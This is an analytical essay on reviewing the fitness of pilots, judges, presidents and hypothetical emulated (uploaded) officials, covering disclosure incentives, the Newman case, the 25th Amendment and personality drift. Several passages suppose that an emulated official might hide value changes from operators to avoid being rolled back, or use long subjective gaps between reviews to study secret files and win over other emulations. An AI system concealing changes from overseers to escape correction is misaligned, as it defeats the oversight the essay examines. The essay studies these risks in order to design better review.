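Some European countries let pilots keep flying only if the risk that a medical condition will incapacitate them, in the air or on the ground, is at most 1 percent a year. International guidance derives this figure as follows:

1. The tolerable rate of fatal accidents is one in 10 million flying hours.
2. Pilot failure should account for at most a tenth of these, and medical incapacitation for at most a tenth of pilot failures. That allows one medical accident in a billion hours.
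3. At most a tenth of a flight is critical, and the second pilot should fail to take over at most once in 100 cases. One incapacitation in a million hours is therefore acceptable.
4. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, which gives a limit of 1 percent per year.

The calculation fails if one pilot deliberately crashes the plane, because the other may be unable to stop it. BEA therefore removed the factor of 100 for the second pilot and proposed an annual limit of 0.01 percent, or one pilot in 10,000, for mental disorders that might lead to such an act.

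Testing cannot easily achieve this. Because the fault is so rare, most of the pilots a test flagged would be healthy, just as most people flagged by polygraph screening for spies would be innocent. A sick pilot could also lie, or feel well on the day of the test. Most of the specialists BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots, though BEA recommended closer follow-up for those with a history of mental illness. To assess the rest, doctors depend largely on what the pilots tell them.

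### How many pilots keep quiet

*Mental health of airline pilots in France* describes an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots. Of these, 28.3 percent did not want to tell their aviation doctor about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. 54.0 percent said they would report symptoms under a procedure that guaranteed no effect on their careers. In the previous year, 2.7 percent had suicidal thoughts.

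The respondents may not be typical. Pilots who resented the medical system may have been more likely to answer, while others with something to hide may have distrusted even an anonymous form. If the invitation reached 8,000 pilots and nobody who ignored it shared the fear, the true figure would be about 4 percent, not 28. If the most frightened pilots stayed away, it could be higher than 28. The survey also measured what pilots said they would do, not what they did.

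BEA cites older figures from an American company that advised pilots on medical questions. Between 1992 and 1997, the company took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended antidepressants, which would have grounded them. About 60 percent said they would refuse the drugs and keep flying. Another 15 percent planned to take them secretly, and 25 percent to take sick leave. These callers were also self-selected. Pilots who had already decided to report their illness had less reason to call, but so did those determined to tell nobody.

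*Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety* summarizes later research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found similar fears among American pilots. Military aviators often acknowledged avoiding medical care because they might lose their flying status.

Toxicology provides evidence that does not depend on volunteers. A 2003 study described by BEA looked at 61 pilots who died in American accidents between 1990 and 2001 with traces of a common type of antidepressant in their bodies. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition, and only three of those had reported taking the drug. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that unreported health problems played a part in at least 5 percent of fatal accidents in American general aviation in 2015, a category that excludes scheduled airlines. These studies confirm that some pilots hide illness, but pilots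 who die in crashes are not a representative sample either.

Depression seems to be about as common among pilots as in the general population. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* gives a range of 1.9 to 12.6 percent for major depression and says that disproportionately few pilots disclose it. Because the range is wide, a doctor cannot judge how much a particular group of pilots is hiding from its number of disclosures alone.

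### How review can reduce what reviewers know

Suppose 100 pilots become depressed and behave as those American callers said they would. Under a rule that grounds anyone taking antidepressants, 25 stop flying. The other 75 keep flying without supervision, 60 of them untreated.

Now suppose the authorities let some pilots fly while taking approved drugs, and 70 come forward. Doctors ground 20 and let 50 return under supervision, while 30 keep their illness secret. More pilots with depression are flying, 80 instead of 75, but only 30 of them are unsupervised. The new rule is safer if each supervised pilot poses less than 90 percent of the risk of an unsupervised one. The figure of 70 is invented, but the example shows how a more lenient rule could improve safety by making people more willing to report illness.

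Strict rules also weaken other checks. A pilot who avoids doctors has no diagnosis or prescription for a record search to find. If the people who come forward tend to have milder problems, reviewers may underestimate how serious the hidden ones are.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tries to reassure pilots by saying that it ultimately denies a certificate to only about 0.1 percent of applicants who disclose health problems. This figure leaves out anyone who hid a problem or never applied. A pilot may also reasonably fear months without work even if the FAA eventually approves the application. Some airmen in the nuclear program similarly avoided treatment when it could take them off duty.

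An emulated official might have even more to lose by reporting a change in values or judgment. If the operators usually responded by restoring an earlier save, the official would lose everything learned since then, perhaps years of subjective life. Continued pay would do little to make up for that.

### Do the remedies work?

Peer support programs let a troubled pilot talk confidentially to trained colleagues before approaching an employer or aviation doctor. Germany's Mayday Foundation helped 300 to 400 pilots a year, and a program at American Airlines received three to five calls a day, but BEA could not obtain reliable data on whether such programs work. Confidentiality encourages pilots to call but makes the results harder to study. The Germanwings co-pilot had access to such a program, but investigators found no record that he used it.

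Protecting income addresses the financial reason to hide an illness. EDF, the French electricity company, moves medically unfit nuclear plant workers to other jobs at the same pay, and its doctors told BEA that employees felt free to report illness. Train drivers at SNCF, the French national railway, may lose income if they fail a medical assessment, and company representatives said employees worried about this. The contrast supports income protection, but it comes from interviews with people who worked for the two companies rather than a count of hidden illnesses. EDF's small teams may also have made problems easier to notice. Pilots who love flying might hide an illness even if they would keep their salary.

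The best evidence on returning to duty comes from Australia, which has allowed some pilots to fly while taking antidepressants since 1987. Researchers identified 481 people with aviation medical certificates who were prescribed these drugs between 1993 and 2004, and compared them with a matched group. The antidepressant group had 18 accidents and 113 less serious incidents, and the comparison group had 15 accidents and 131 incidents. Neither difference was statistically significant.

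This is reassuring, but accidents were too rare to settle the question. If the two counts are treated as independent, the true accident rate in the antidepressant group could plausibly have been anywhere from 40 percent lower than the other group's to about 2.4 times as high. The comparison also doesn't show how many more pilots reported depression because the rules had changed.

An airline can guarantee a sick pilot's salary, but it cannot safely guarantee a return to flying. Some pilots will not recover, and a pilot with active psychosis should not fly. Doctors can honestly promise only a prompt decision and a fair chance to return. That may be enough to persuade a pilot with mild depression to report it, but pilots with the most serious illnesses would still have the strongest reason to hide them.

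Authorities could instead require doctors to report dangerous pilots, as Canada, Israel and Norway do. The BEA recommended clear European reporting rules, with legal protection for the doctors. A reporting requirement might have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot after March 10. But if he had known about it, he might have avoided doctors or lied about his job. A high threshold for reporting, such as suspected psychosis in a working pilot, would reduce this risk because pilots with ordinary depression could still speak freely.

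### Rule changes through 2026

BEA urged authorities to adopt its proposals as a package, because changing only some of the rules could do harm. Requiring doctors to report patients without protecting the patients' incomes, for example, would give pilots another reason to avoid care.

Since February 2021, European Union rules adopted in 2018 have required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support program. The assessment may identify some unsuitable recruits, but it cannot reveal an illness that begins years later.

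Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals* that the FAA made it easier to renew medical certificates in July 2026. The agency still decides whether to approve a pilot with anxiety, depression or a related condition for the first time, but an aviation medical examiner can then renew the certificate without sending the case back. The FAA also stopped requiring reports from chief pilots for most antidepressant applications. This gives pilots more privacy from their managers, but the FAA loses a supervisor's observations.

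In September, the Senate unanimously passed two bills on pilots' health. One would reduce barriers to treatment and speed up medical approvals, while the other would require a clear list of permitted medicines (Daleo, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*, 2026). The first bill includes $15 million a year in funding, according to AirPro News' *Senate Passes FAA Mental Health in Aviation Act S. 3257* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law yet. In October, FAA officials discussed ways to reduce the backlog of medical reviews (Ryan, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*, 2026).

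Pilots returning after drug or alcohol dependence still face closer monitoring through a program called HIMS. Ryan's *FAA Accepts HIMS Reform Petition For Review* (2026) reports that the FAA agreed in August to consider a pilot group's petition to change that monitoring and the path back to an unrestricted certificate. Less monitoring might encourage more pilots to seek treatment, but it could also let a relapse go unnoticed for longer.

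The new renewal process for anxiety and depression only partly solves the Germanwings problem. If a pilot develops new psychiatric symptoms or the condition worsens, the examiner must send the case back to the FAA. This precaution is reasonable, but a pilot who feels the illness returning can still avoid the delay by not reporting the symptoms.

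## Fitness review of people who hold public office

A commander can take a missile officer off nuclear duty on suspicion alone, and an aviation authority can withdraw a pilot's medical certificate. Nobody has similar power over a US federal judge or president. Federal judges serve for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeaching and convicting them of serious wrongdoing, so illness is not grounds for removal. Presidents command many of the people who might review them. Colleagues, subordinates or rivals usually review such officials, who may be able to refuse to cooperate.

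### Judge Newman and her colleagues

Judge Pauline Newman has served since 1984 on the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most patent appeals. In March 2023, when Newman was 95, Chief Judge Kimberly Moore opened a complaint against her. A decision published by U.S. Courts quotes Moore's finding of probable cause to believe that Newman's health had left her unable to do an active judge's work and that her "habitual delays" were harming the court.

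The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980 lets federal judges investigate one another. Moore and two colleagues formed a special committee, which ordered Newman to hand over medical records, sit for an interview and see specialists of its choosing, one of whom would give her several hours of neuropsychological tests of memory, attention and reasoning. She refused. The committee then stopped investigating her fitness and considered whether her refusal was misconduct. Her fellow judges, sitting as the court's judicial council, decided that it was, and in September 2023 they suspended her from new cases for a year. They renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025.

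A refusal is much easier to prove than a failing memory, so the council could suspend Newman without establishing that anything was wrong with her. It had few other options. A majority of its judges could certify to the president that she was disabled, which would allow him to appoint an additional judge, but her colleagues explained in the Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025) that they could not sign such a certificate without the test results.

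### The evidence about her memory

In sworn statements, more than a dozen court employees described Newman as confused, angry, apparently paranoid and unable to retain simple instructions. One computer technician had noticed her forgetting routine tasks "over the last few years". According to the Federal Circuit's *Report & Recommendation of the Special Committee* (2025), her medical records listed "memory impairment" as a problem in April 2022, a year before the complaint. They also showed that she had twice been in the hospital after fainting. In 2023 she told one doctor that she had fainted once and had not been admitted, and a year later she told another that she had never fainted.

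Newman's lawyers cite three doctors who examined her and found her fit. In *Rule 21(a) Response to the Special Committee's Report and Recommendation*, Dolin, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) point out that the committee's own three experts had not examined her and never concluded that she was disabled. They attribute her computer trouble to changes in the court's sign-on system in December 2022 and February 2023, and some other episodes to the stress of the investigation. They also note that the staff witnesses' jobs depended on Moore, who had opened the case and was helping to judge it.

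Each side found weaknesses in the other's evidence. The sign-on changes cannot explain problems that technicians had already been seeing for a year or more. One of Newman's doctors, the neurologist Ted Rothstein, testified that he had recommended the neuropsychological tests to her, though he also called her "cognitively quite intact" and did not expect the tests to show anything different. Another, Regina Carney, said she had not assessed fitness for duty, which would have required more testing. The third, Aaron Filler, relied partly on a brain scan that the committee's experts said doctors do not use to rule out cognitive impairment, and he overlooked 68 mentions of fainting in her records. But Newman scored better on Carney's screening test than on Rothstein's earlier one, which would be unexpected if she had steadily worsening dementia.

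The tests would have been worth doing, because serious impairment is far more common among people in their late nineties than spying is among laboratory staff. Suppose one in five working judges of that age were unfit, and a test had the same error rates as the strict polygraph in the National Research Council's example, flagging 80 percent of the unfit and 16 percent of the fit. About 56 percent of the judges it flagged would be unfit, compared with about 6 percent of those it passed. The one-in-five figure is invented, and testers have few other 99-year-olds' scores for comparison. Even so, a good or bad result would probably have been more informative than further argument about passwords.

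### Three years without a finding

The case went through both the judiciary's internal process and the ordinary courts:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Moore opens the complaint |
| May 2023 | Newman sues Moore and the council |
| September 2023 | The council suspends Newman for a year |
| February 2024 | A national committee of judges upholds the suspension |
| July 2024 | A district court dismisses the last of her claims |
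| September 2024 | The council renews the suspension |
| August 2025 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the dismissal, and the council renews the suspension again |
| March 2026 | The national committee upholds the second renewal |
| June 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear her case |
| August 2026 | Chief Justice John Roberts transfers the case to another circuit |

The main legal dispute was whether the council had in effect removed her. The 1980 law allows a suspension only "on a temporary basis for a time certain" and forbids judges to remove a colleague. Newman argued that a suspension her colleagues could renew every year amounted to removal. Patently-O's *Judge Newman Asks the Supreme Court to Intervene* (2026) agreed that she had been removed in every practical respect, since she had issued her last opinion in late 2023. The council replied that she could end the suspension at any time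 by taking one day of tests.

The Judicial Conference Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability sided with the council in *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026). It noted that Newman still had her title, salary, office and a law clerk, and that the council had considered substantial new evidence before renewing the suspension. But it said each suspension must rest on its own facts, which suggests it would not accept automatic renewals forever.

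No ordinary court has decided most of Judge Newman's constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit held that a 2001 precedent barred it from reviewing them, according to the ABA Journal's *DC Circuit cites 'constitutional concerns' even as it rejects challenge to suspension*. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Kills Judge Newman’s Appeal While Hinting at Constitutional Problems* (2025) reported that the court nevertheless said she had raised "important and serious questions". After the Supreme Court declined to hear her case, one of her lawyers complained in IPWatchdog's *High Court Denies Judge Newman’s Case Against CAFC Chief Judge* (2026) that her claims would never be decided on their merits.

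Newman had repeatedly offered to see doctors chosen by judges of a different circuit, but her colleagues would not ask to transfer the case until she had taken the tests. They reasoned that they were judging only her refusal to take them, so they did not have to testify about her memory. The national committee accepted this, but warned that a later hearing on her fitness might be unfair if the same judges acted as witnesses, investigators and adjudicators.

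The council's position was legally defensible but probably a mistake in practice. Transfers have precedent. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for more accountable courts, lists at least 20, including the complaints against Brett Kavanaugh in 2018. An early transfer would have had little downside and would have shown whether Newman meant her offer. Instead, the court was without one of its judges for three years, and nobody established whether she could do the job.

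Roberts's order, which became public in October 2026, transferred the case to the Eleventh Circuit's judicial council in Atlanta (McDermott, 2026, *After Three Years, Chief Justice Transfers Newman’s Case to Eleventh Circuit*). *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot* (Perez, 2026) described the move as a new chance for Newman to argue for reinstatement. The national committee had already said it expected her to keep her promise to undergo an examination if the case was transferred. Law360's *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer* reported lawyers' concern that the new proceedings might not be transparent. The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have published a decision yet. A Republican member of the House has introduced a bill to limit judicial suspensions (Law360, *Newman Saga Prompts Bill To Limit Judicial Suspensions*).

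### Major Hering's question

The Personnel Reliability Program covers the officers who would launch a nuclear missile but not the president, who alone can order a launch. Nobody certifies the president as reliable, and the rule that two people must act together applies only to those who carry out the order. The crew checks the codes to confirm that the order is authentic, but an order from a president in the middle of a psychotic episode could also pass that check.

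In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering was training to join a missile crew. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* recounts that he asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. President Richard Nixon was deeply depressed about the Watergate scandal at the time. Hering later said he had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

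The Air Force took Hering off the course and began proceedings to discharge him, holding that a launch officer did not need to know the answer to his question. Hering, who had served for more than 20 years, appealed and lost, and later worked as a truck driver. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) argues that the service's reliability standard was meant to weed out trainees who asked such questions, and that it in effect defined sanity as a willingness to kill millions on command. That reading is polemical, but a commander today could still decide that a persistent questioner lacked the required positive attitude.

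The Air Force had a reason for not wanting crews to judge the president. Two lieutenants underground have no evidence about the president's state of mind, and an enemy who expected them to hesitate might be less afraid to attack. But this is an argument for placing the check closer to the president rather than for having none. Senior officials have improvised such checks. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defense secretary, later said he had told commanders to consult him about unusual orders from the White House. In January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded officers that he should be involved in any launch procedure. Neither man had the legal power to veto an order.

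### Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment

The Constitution does provide a way to take power from a president who cannot do the job. Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967, works as follows:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to discharge the office. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
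2. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists, and then resumes power unless the vice president and a majority of the department heads repeat their declaration within four days.
3. If they repeat it, Congress normally has 21 days to decide.
4. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of both houses vote that the president is unable to serve.

Nobody has ever invoked section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Presidents have voluntarily handed over power under section 3 for a few hours during a colonoscopy. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, aides drafted the papers for section 4 and then put them away. In 1987, an adviser to Reagan's new chief of staff suggested considering section 4 because White House staff had described the president as inattentive. The chief of staff and his team watched Reagan at a meeting, found him alert and dropped the idea. After the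 attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the House urged Vice President Mike Pence to invoke section 4 against Donald Trump. Pence refused, writing that the amendment was not a means of punishment.

The people who must start the process have little reason to. The president chose all of them and can dismiss department heads who seem to be wavering. If they fail, they face an angry president who is back in office. Keeping a president out is also harder than removal by impeachment, because it takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, while impeachment needs only a simple majority in the House and two-thirds in the Senate. The amendment does not define "unable". Its drafters were thinking mainly of presidents in a coma or crippled by a stroke, and it suits those cases best. It would be much harder to use against a president who was slowly losing judgment but could still write a letter saying that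 nothing was wrong.

### A standing medical commission

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment allows Congress to give the department heads' role in declaring a president unable to serve to another body, and several people have proposed a medical one. In 1994, former president Jimmy Carter called for a panel of doctors who were not treating the president. Most members of a working group that took up his appeal opposed a standing panel and preferred to rely on the president's own physician.

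Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, introduced bills in 2017 and 2020 to create a commission. Under the 2020 bill, it would have had 17 members, a mix of doctors and former senior officials. Leaders of both parties in Congress would have chosen 16 of them. The commission would have examined the president at the request of both houses, and could have taken into account a president's refusal to be examined. Congress has not passed either bill, and a president would have an obvious reason to veto one.

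Members of such a commission would know more about medicine than the department heads and would not owe their jobs to the president. But the vice president would still have to agree to any declaration, so the commission could not act alone. A president might also refuse to be examined, as Newman did. The commission would then have to choose between doing nothing and treating the refusal as evidence of illness, although a healthy president who distrusted its members might refuse too.

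### Removal by rivals

The main argument against reviewing elected officials is that their opponents would use the review to undo an election. This happened in Ecuador in 1997, when Congress voted 44 to 34 to remove President Abdalá Bucaram for "mental incapacity", although no doctor had examined him. The medical ground was useful to his opponents mainly because it required fewer votes than impeachment, which needed a two-thirds majority they did not have.

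Doctors also have political opinions. During the 1964 presidential campaign, the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. Hardly any of the 2,417 psychiatrists who replied can have met him, but 1,189 said he was unfit and only 571 said they did not know enough to answer. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won. The American Psychiatric Association later told its members not to offer professional opinions on public figures they had not examined.

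Those who want more review can point to Woodrow Wilson, who had a severe stroke in October 1919. His wife and doctor hid how ill he was, and he remained president for another 17 months while officials struggled to get decisions from him. Elections are a slow substitute for review. Joe Biden ended his reelection campaign in July 2024, after a faltering debate performance led many Democrats to doubt his fitness. He stayed in office until the following January, and no independent panel examined him.

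Ecuador's example is a reason to keep the threshold for removal high, but it is not an argument against examining presidents. Doctors could report their findings, and elected politicians could decide by a large majority what to do about them. Testing on a fixed schedule would also help. Newman's colleagues ordered her tests only after they began to suspect her, so complying could look like accepting the accusation. If doctors outside the court gave every judge over a certain age the same tests each year, nobody would have to accuse a colleague first. Rivals could still leak an embarrassing result, and an official might hide symptoms from the examiners as pilots do. These problems seem easier to manage than a removal procedure that nobody dares to start.

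### Whether power changes people

Holding power, like age or illness, might make an official unfit. David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist, argued in the journal *Brain* in 2009 that power can change a leader's personality. They called this "hubris syndrome" and listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, identifying oneself with the nation, and certainty that history or God will vindicate one's decisions. A diagnosis required at least three, including one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. They thought it was most likely after years of great success with few constraints, and that it usually faded once the leader lost power.

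Owen and Davidson reviewed about a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. They found full hubris syndrome in only a handful, including George W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

The evidence for hubris syndrome is weak. Owen and his co-author diagnosed the leaders from biographies and public records, and they knew who each leader was and how their decisions had turned out. Owen had helped to found a party that opposed Thatcher. He had also already published a book about hubris in Bush and Blair, so finding the syndrome in those two was not an independent test of the idea. Leaders who win repeatedly may also have been unusually self-confident from the start. Even a real change in behavior may not be a change in personality. A prime minister with a large majority can ignore colleagues whom a weaker one would have to listen to, and that behavior would also end when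 the prime minister left office.

Owen and several colleagues later studied the language of three prime ministers in Parliament and found that Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often the longer he was in office. This is better evidence because it compares Blair with his earlier self, but the change could also reflect the topics he was asked about, such as the war in Iraq.

Experiments can separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it, though only on a small scale. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to recall having power over someone, and others to recall someone having power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew it backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the second. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less likely to consider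 how others see things. But the study was small and the feeling lasted only minutes, so we can learn little from it about the effects of ten years in government. Researchers could learn more by comparing how politicians who narrowly won office and those who narrowly lost change over time.

Democracies do not have to settle this question, because elections and term limits remove most leaders before a slow change can go very far. But these limits are set in calendar time, and an emulated official running at 100 times human speed would spend ten subjective years in power in about five weeks, long before the first election.

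## How much an emulated official could change between check-ins

Reviewers schedule reviews by calendar time. The Energy Department recertifies people who work on nuclear explosives every year, and clearance holders update their security questionnaires every five years. A fast emulation would live through much more than a year between yearly reviews. We can easily calculate how much more, but predicting how much the official would change in that time is hard because the only evidence comes from people who lived at ordinary speed.

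### Calendar time and subjective time

Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the speed ratio, so an official running at 100 times human speed would experience 100 years between yearly reviews. Reviewers who want to see the official every five subjective years can divide five years by the speed ratio to get the calendar time between reviews. At 1,000 times human speed, that is about 44 hours.

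| Speed ratio | Subjective time between yearly reviews | Calendar time in which five subjective years pass | Subjective length of a one-hour interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 1 year | 5 hours |
| 10 | 10 years | 6 months | 10 hours |
| 100 | 100 years | 18 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 44 hours | 42 days |

The skeptical LessWrong memo puts the highest speed ratio possible on current chips at five. At that ratio, a yearly check-in would match the old five-year reinvestigation for Top Secret clearances, and existing methods might need little change. The difficulties grow at the much higher speeds Salamon imagines.

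At a speed ratio of 1,000, operators could slow the official to human speed for an hour-long interview, but colleagues still running at full speed would be without them for what felt like 42 days. Longer reviews would disrupt work more. Suppose operators paused the official after every five subjective years so that reviewers could investigate for two weeks. The official would work for 44 hours and then stop for 14 days, averaging about 115 times human speed. Even with infinitely fast computers, the average could not exceed about 130 times human speed, because the reviewers would still need two weeks.

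As with the old clearance reinvestigations, a fault that begins at a random moment goes undetected for half the interval on average. With yearly reviews and a speed ratio of 100, that is six calendar months, or 50 subjective years. This assumes the next review always finds the fault. If each review finds it only 80 percent of the time, the average rises to three-quarters of an interval, or 75 subjective years.

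Whether six months or 50 years is the better measure depends on the type of harm. An official who needs human signatures to move money can steal only as fast as people sign, but one who wants to study secret files or win over other emulations could use all 50 years.

### What long studies of personality found

Psychologists often measure how stable personality is by testing a group twice, years apart, and correlating the scores. A correlation near 1 means people kept almost the same positions relative to one another, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second.

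Adults' personalities change little over short periods. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) reports correlations above .9 over one year in a large German survey. It also cites a model in which stable traits account for about 70 percent of the differences between people, after setting aside measurement error.

Longer studies found much more change. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies and adjusted the results to a common interval of 6.7 years. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, followed 1,795 Americans for 50 years. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced Scottish schoolchildren 63 years after their teachers rated them, and also summarized older studies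 of adults.

| People studied | Years between tests | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged about 30 | 6.7 | .64 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Adults aged 50 to 70 | 6.7 | about .74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Middle-aged men, retested at about 77 | 30 | .28 to .74 | Harris and colleagues |
| Harvard graduates, from 22 to 67 | 45 | .19 to .38 | Harris and colleagues |
| Americans, from about 16 to 66 | 50 | .23 on average | Damian and colleagues |
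| Scots, from 14 to 77 | 63 | none significantly above zero | Harris and colleagues |

The Scottish result probably exaggerates the change. Only 174 of the original 1,208 children took part at age 77. Teachers made the first ratings, while the participants and someone close to them made the later ones. At 77, participants' self-ratings correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings by people who knew them well, so ratings by different people would have disagreed even if nobody had changed. A more complex analysis that allowed for such differences found some lasting stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood.

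The American study avoided this problem because participants described themselves both times. After correction for measurement error, its average correlation rose to .31. On any given trait, about 40 percent of people had changed by more than measurement error would normally explain, and 97.9 percent had done so on at least one of the ten traits. But if each trait had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 40 percent of people would appear to change on at least one trait even if nobody had.

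Both studies began with teenagers, who were still maturing. Governments would presumably emulate adults, so the studies of Harvard graduates and middle-aged men are a better guide. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combined newer studies, found that how people ranked against each other on personality traits became more stable until young adulthood, with little further increase after 25. An official scanned at 50 might therefore be no more resistant to change than one scanned at 30.

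If 70 percent of these differences were permanent, error-corrected correlations should never fall below about .7. The 50-year average of .31 is far lower, though the early start explains some of the gap. Over a dozen years, a trait that never changes is hard to tell apart from one that changes very slowly. An emulated official might have time for slow changes to become large.

Reviewers may also expect too little change. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 887 Americans on how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated personality traits among the most stable. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of these traits change about as much as those of life satisfaction, self-esteem and many other characteristics the respondents thought less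 stable.

Wright and colleagues also separated net change from cumulative change, which adds up every yearly movement regardless of direction. Average conscientiousness was about half a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely people differ) higher at 90 than at 15, but its yearly movements added up to 1.9 standard deviations. Some of that total may be noise, since random errors in either direction add to it. Still, reviewers who compared an official only with the person they met at the last check-in could miss 20 subjective years of recklessness that ended before the next one.

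None of these studies measured loyalty, and they provide little evidence about judgment. A conscientious official might stay just as conscientious after changing sides, which would make them a more dangerous traitor. Stable scores on a personality test would therefore be weak evidence that an official was still fit.

### Isolated service in Antarctica

An official who ran much faster than humans would also be cut off from them. At 1,000 times human speed, the official would experience a ten-minute wait for a human's answer as about a week. Winter crews at Antarctic research stations are a partial comparison. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* describes crews who may have no way to leave, little privacy, and the same few companions and surroundings for months.

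*Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues) analyzed records of 657 American men who spent the winter in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. Navy psychologists and psychiatrists had found all of them fit to go. On a scale covering loneliness, poor sleep, irritability and similar symptoms, their average score rose from 7.2 early in the winter to 9.1 late in it.

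Tests before departure were poor at predicting who would struggle. Palinkas and colleagues report that among 119 people who wintered in 1989, the only independent predictor of depressive symptoms late in the winter was having such symptoms before leaving. In the older group, men who had seemed highly motivated at screening later got lower ratings for leadership. *Mental health, physical symptoms and biomarkers of stress during prolonged exposure* (2021), a study of two stations, likewise found that measurements at the start had little predictive value. USC Dworak-Peck, a school of social work, quotes Palinkas as saying that many people who cope badly had no history of mental disorder.

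An earlier report, *Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic*, was more favorable to screening. It found a significant correlation between psychiatrists' predictions and later performance, though it urged caution because of limitations in the data. The two views may be compatible, because screeners had already turned away the least suitable candidates. The later studies therefore show that the remaining candidates are hard to rank, but not that screening is useless.

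Crews can also deteriorate in ways that a standard health questionnaire misses. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* followed expedition members from April to September. Their scores for depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. But the share who considered their team at least moderately cohesive fell from 96.3 to 58.3 percent, and the share who reported at least moderate relationship conflict rose from 29.6 to 73.0 percent. An emulated official might similarly pass a medical assessment while falling out with colleagues.

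At a speed ratio of 100, those six months would pass in less than two days, so a team of emulations could fall apart over a weekend. Reviewers could not count on knowing when to check. Palinkas and colleagues found that mood at the South Pole was worse in the second half of the winter, but the 2021 study found a steady decline in positive emotions, with no dip specific to the third quarter.

The harm often seems to be temporary. In *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel*, Palinkas (1986) compared 327 Navy men who had wintered in Antarctica with a control group and found no significant difference in their rates of hospital admission over the following 12 months. Admissions reveal only serious illness, so the men may have changed in smaller ways. Polar service can also do people good, and many return with higher self-esteem and volunteer to go again.

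Antarctic crews knew roughly when the winter would end, and they went home afterward to families and ordinary work. An emulated official might have neither reassurance. But operators could provide pleasant virtual surroundings and plenty of emulated company, so the official need not be as isolated as a winter crew.

### Beyond a human lifetime

No data exist on how a human mind changes over more than a human lifetime, so any figure for 100 or 500 years is an extrapolation. The 63-year Scottish study was the longest its researchers knew of.

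The corrected 50-year correlation of .31 is consistent with very different extrapolations. An earlier model that Damian and colleagues discuss predicts that correlations level off at around .2, before correction for measurement error, because genes and other lasting influences keep drawing people back toward how they used to be. If .31 is already near such a floor, an official would still bear some resemblance to the original after 200 years. If stability instead keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, the correlation would fall to about .10 after 100 years and .01 after 200.

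An emulation might also age differently from a person. Some changes in people come from hormones, illness, parenthood or retirement, which an emulated official might never experience. But the official would accumulate more memories than any human brain has held, and small errors in the emulation could build up. It is unclear whether the official would change more or less than a person who lived as long.

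In the late 1980s, commanders decertified about 3 percent of people in the Personnel Reliability Program each year. If that rate stayed constant and nobody joined or returned, half the group would be gone after 23 years and only about 5 percent would remain after 100. At a speed ratio of 100, 100 years would pass for an emulated official between two yearly reviews.

There are several reasons not to apply the 5 percent figure to emulated officials. The rate measures how many people commanders removed, not how many were unfit. Between 1975 and 1990, drugs and alcohol accounted for 41 percent of removals, and an emulation might have no access to either. Without those removals, the yearly rate would be about 1.8 percent, and 17 percent of the group would remain after a century.

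People also differ in how likely they are to fail. Suppose a tenth of the group had a 20 percent chance of removal each year, and everyone else had about a 1.1 percent chance. The rate in the first year would still be 3 percent, but 29 percent of the group would remain after a century, because commanders would remove nearly all the vulnerable people early. But the rate could rise over time if very long service caused problems that no missile officer has served long enough to develop.

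Many emulated officials might be copies of one person. Human officers mostly fail independently, but copies in similar jobs might all develop the same fault within a few subjective years. Operators would then learn little from an average removal rate about the danger of losing the whole group at once.

### The cost of reviewing more often

More frequent check-ins would find faults sooner, but each one is another chance to flag a fit official by mistake. If *f* is the false positive rate of one review, *n* is the number of reviews and the errors are independent, then:

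**chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

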